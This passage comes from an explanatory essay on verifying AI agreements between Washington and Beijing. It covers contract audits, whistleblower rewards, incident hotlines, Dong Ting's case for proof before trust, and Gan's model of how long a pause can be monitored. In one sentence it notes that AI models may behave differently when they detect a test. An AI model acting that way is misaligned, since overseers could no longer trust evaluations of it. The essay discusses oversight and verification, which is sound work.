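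A dishonest company could sell through a reseller or subsidiary that the audit didn't cover. Avellar and Grunewald see a similar weakness in checks on chip buyers. Comparing a buyer's stated plans with its known line of business takes few resources, but they rate the method's effectiveness as low. Secret military contracts are a harder problem, because only an auditor with a security clearance could read them, and Beijing might not believe an auditor whom the Pentagon had cleared.

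The audit would also cover only the contract's terms. At Anthropic, it could have confirmed that the company had excluded two uses of Claude, but not that the Pentagon was respecting the exclusions.

### Protecting whistleblowers

An insider can reveal almost any kind of broken promise, including one about how soldiers use a weapon. Brundage proposes a worldwide system of rewards for people who expose false claims about AI, for example when an armed force breaks its own rule on keeping a person involved in decisions to kill. Scher points to an American program that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. He adds that an offer of asylum might have to include the informant's family.

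In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claims, whereas most technical methods they examine need years of research. History partly supports them. Defectors exposed the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, but the Soviet expansion had already been under way for nearly two decades.

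Silence can therefore reassure a rival only if insiders had a real chance to speak. Suppose a scheme would expose half of all secret competitors within five years and produce no false reports. In the running example, 27 abstainers and 42 secret competitors made the cheap pledge. After five years, the 27 abstainers and 21 of the competitors would have no report against them, so the rival's estimate that an unreported pledger is abstaining rises from 39 to 56 per cent. After the costly pledge, the same silence would raise the estimate from 79 to 89 per cent, enough for the rival to hold back.

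A government can make exposure less likely by telling very few people a program's purpose. The other side's intelligence service could also plant a false informant, as the FBI and the US Army did when they told Moscow that the American biological program was continuing. Somebody would have to check the reports before rewarding or acting on them.

### What hotlines and incident notices can do

Confidence-building measures require much less of governments. Lonergan expects that the AI channel Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 will not change the balance of AI power between them, but she thinks such measures could reduce tension and the risk that an accident leads to war. She thinks both governments have an interest in these measures because both worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen miscalculation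 and escalate conflicts.

Suppose an uncrewed American boat loses its radio link and heads for a Chinese destroyer. A quick call from the Americans could stop the destroyer's captain from treating the boat's approach as an attack. The captain has some reason to believe the call, since both sides want to avoid an accidental battle, and can watch whether the boat changes course. But a navy that had attacked on purpose would also claim a malfunction.

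The call gives no information about how many other boats the United States is building. A country that had promised to build none would report no incidents, whether it was keeping the promise or secretly breaking it.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting existing military channels, including a defence telephone link and regular talks on safety at sea. Technical experts and companies would take part, and the two sides would review incidents afterwards. Over time, these reviews could show whether a country's first explanations tended to be accurate. A record of accurate explanations would be some evidence of honesty, though a government might be truthful about accidents and still lie about its weapons.

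### Dong Ting's case for proof before trust

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues, against a common view, that Washington and Beijing can cooperate on AI without first rebuilding trust. Cold War rivals used satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections to reduce their need for trust before they trusted each other. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and other countries to develop equivalent tools for AI.

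Dong writes about the safety of powerful civilian models, but the problem Dong describes with pledges also fits military AI. To Washington, a safety pledge without outside checks "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". Beijing sees tests that American institutions design for American companies as serving those companies' interests, and each side's suspicion then confirms the other's.

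The proposed remedy includes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. For a weapon, such a record could show whether an operator approved a strike. Dong also says that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's inner workings. That is true in principle, but according to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, such proofs still take so much computing power that they suit only narrow tasks in AI.

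Dong accepts that verification can't remove politics, because governments will still argue about where to draw the lines. AI models also change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so a one-time certificate is of little use. Dong therefore wants continuous, independent and jointly designed checks. The argument is strongest for research that two rivals can do together without opening any military site. It is weaker where the proof would have to come from the weapons themselves, since a government may be able to build the verification tools and still refuse to use them on its weapons.

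### How long a rival has to respond

Checks can be useful without catching every breach, as long as they catch enough of them early. Nuclear inspectors decide how often to visit by estimating how quickly a country could make enough material for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe that there is no reliable equivalent of this estimate for AI, because nobody can predict AI progress well.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what such an estimate would involve. Two powers, one six months ahead of the other, agree to pause improvements to their most advanced AI models while continuing their safety research. The response window is the time the leader has to act if the follower secretly starts again. It ends when the follower would overtake the leader, or earlier by however long the leader needs to restart its own work.

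At first the window is 12 months, twice the original lead. Before the pause, the follower got about 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As it catches up with a leader that has stopped, it has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

The window then shrinks even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and that their computing capacity doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement after a year would have far more chips than it had on the first day, so it would catch up in 8.6 months, or in 5.7 months if it waited two years. The same could happen with a military pledge, because a country that honestly expands its civilian data centres could also break its promise faster.

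To see when cheating pays, Gan gives each side a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer, and 1 for an open race. If the other side catches the cheat in time, it restarts and the race is on. With *p* as the chance of that, cheating doesn't pay if

$$2.5 \;\ge\; p\times 1+(1-p)\times 3.2,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p\ge 0.32.$$

Monitoring therefore needs to catch only about a third of cheats in time. But each side gains only 1.5 from restraint compared with racing, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. As the window shrinks, catching a third of cheats in time requires more intensive checks, which raises the cost. In the example, the cost reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is down to 6.9 months.

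| Time needed to restart | Monitoring at half the cost | Monitoring at the example's cost | Monitoring at double the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 31.8 | Month 18.9 | Never holds |
| 1 month | Month 30.6 | Month 14.8 | Never holds |
| 2 months | Month 25.4 | Month 10.9 | Never holds |

In the model, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. The model stops there because a party that cheated could not catch up in the 4.2 months left.

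If the leader pauses alone, it can stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This suggests that a country with a clear lead can pause briefly without trusting its rival. A full 12-month pause would use up its lead, though, and leave it no time to respond. Closer rivals have less time. A follower that was still six months behind but had as many chips as the leader and relied entirely on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. At the example's monitoring cost, no agreement between them would hold even on the first day.

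### What the model leaves out

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. In the main example, governments think a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, but the risk is 80 per cent in the scenario behind the model. At the higher figure, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather stay paused than join the race. The follower would know this, so monitoring would not deter it from cheating. Cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly.

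The model's monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment, but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Including that risk would shorten the agreement or prevent it. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas a real government might get a false alarm or have to reveal a spy to prove its case.

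A one-in-three chance of getting caught may deter a cheat who calculates as Gan assumes, but it protects poorly against one who doesn't, since a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A defence ministry might want to catch 80 per cent of cheats in time, but at the start of the pause that would cost each side about 3.6, more than twice what it gains from the agreement.

### How much checking a fast responder needs

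A rival that can respond quickly needs less evidence. In Gan's example, a leader that could restart at once could rely on monitoring that took an average of 31 months to uncover a secret programme. If the leader needed six months to restart, the monitoring would have to uncover the programme in an average of 16 months, which would cost more than either side would pay.

A rival that can respond quickly also needs less confidence before it holds back. If the rival in the running example could catch up soon enough that misplaced trust did no more harm than misplaced distrust, its threshold would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. The 56 per cent confidence it reached after an easily made pledge and five years without a whistleblower would then be enough.

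How quickly a rival can respond to a broken promise depends on what was promised. If a country pledges not to build autonomous drones and then secretly builds thousands, its rival may have months to react after spotting the factories. But a country that has pledged human approval of every attack could drop that requirement in the first minutes of a war, and no peacetime check would give its rival time to respond. The rival has to prepare for that breach in advance, however much it trusts the pledge.

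Preparing for a broken promise can itself look like racing, because a state that keeps its own autonomous weapons designed and ready for production gives the other side a reason to doubt its restraint. Jammers, decoys and better air defences would also reduce the harm from a broken promise. They are less threatening because they are little use in starting an attack, though they could still help protect an attacking force.
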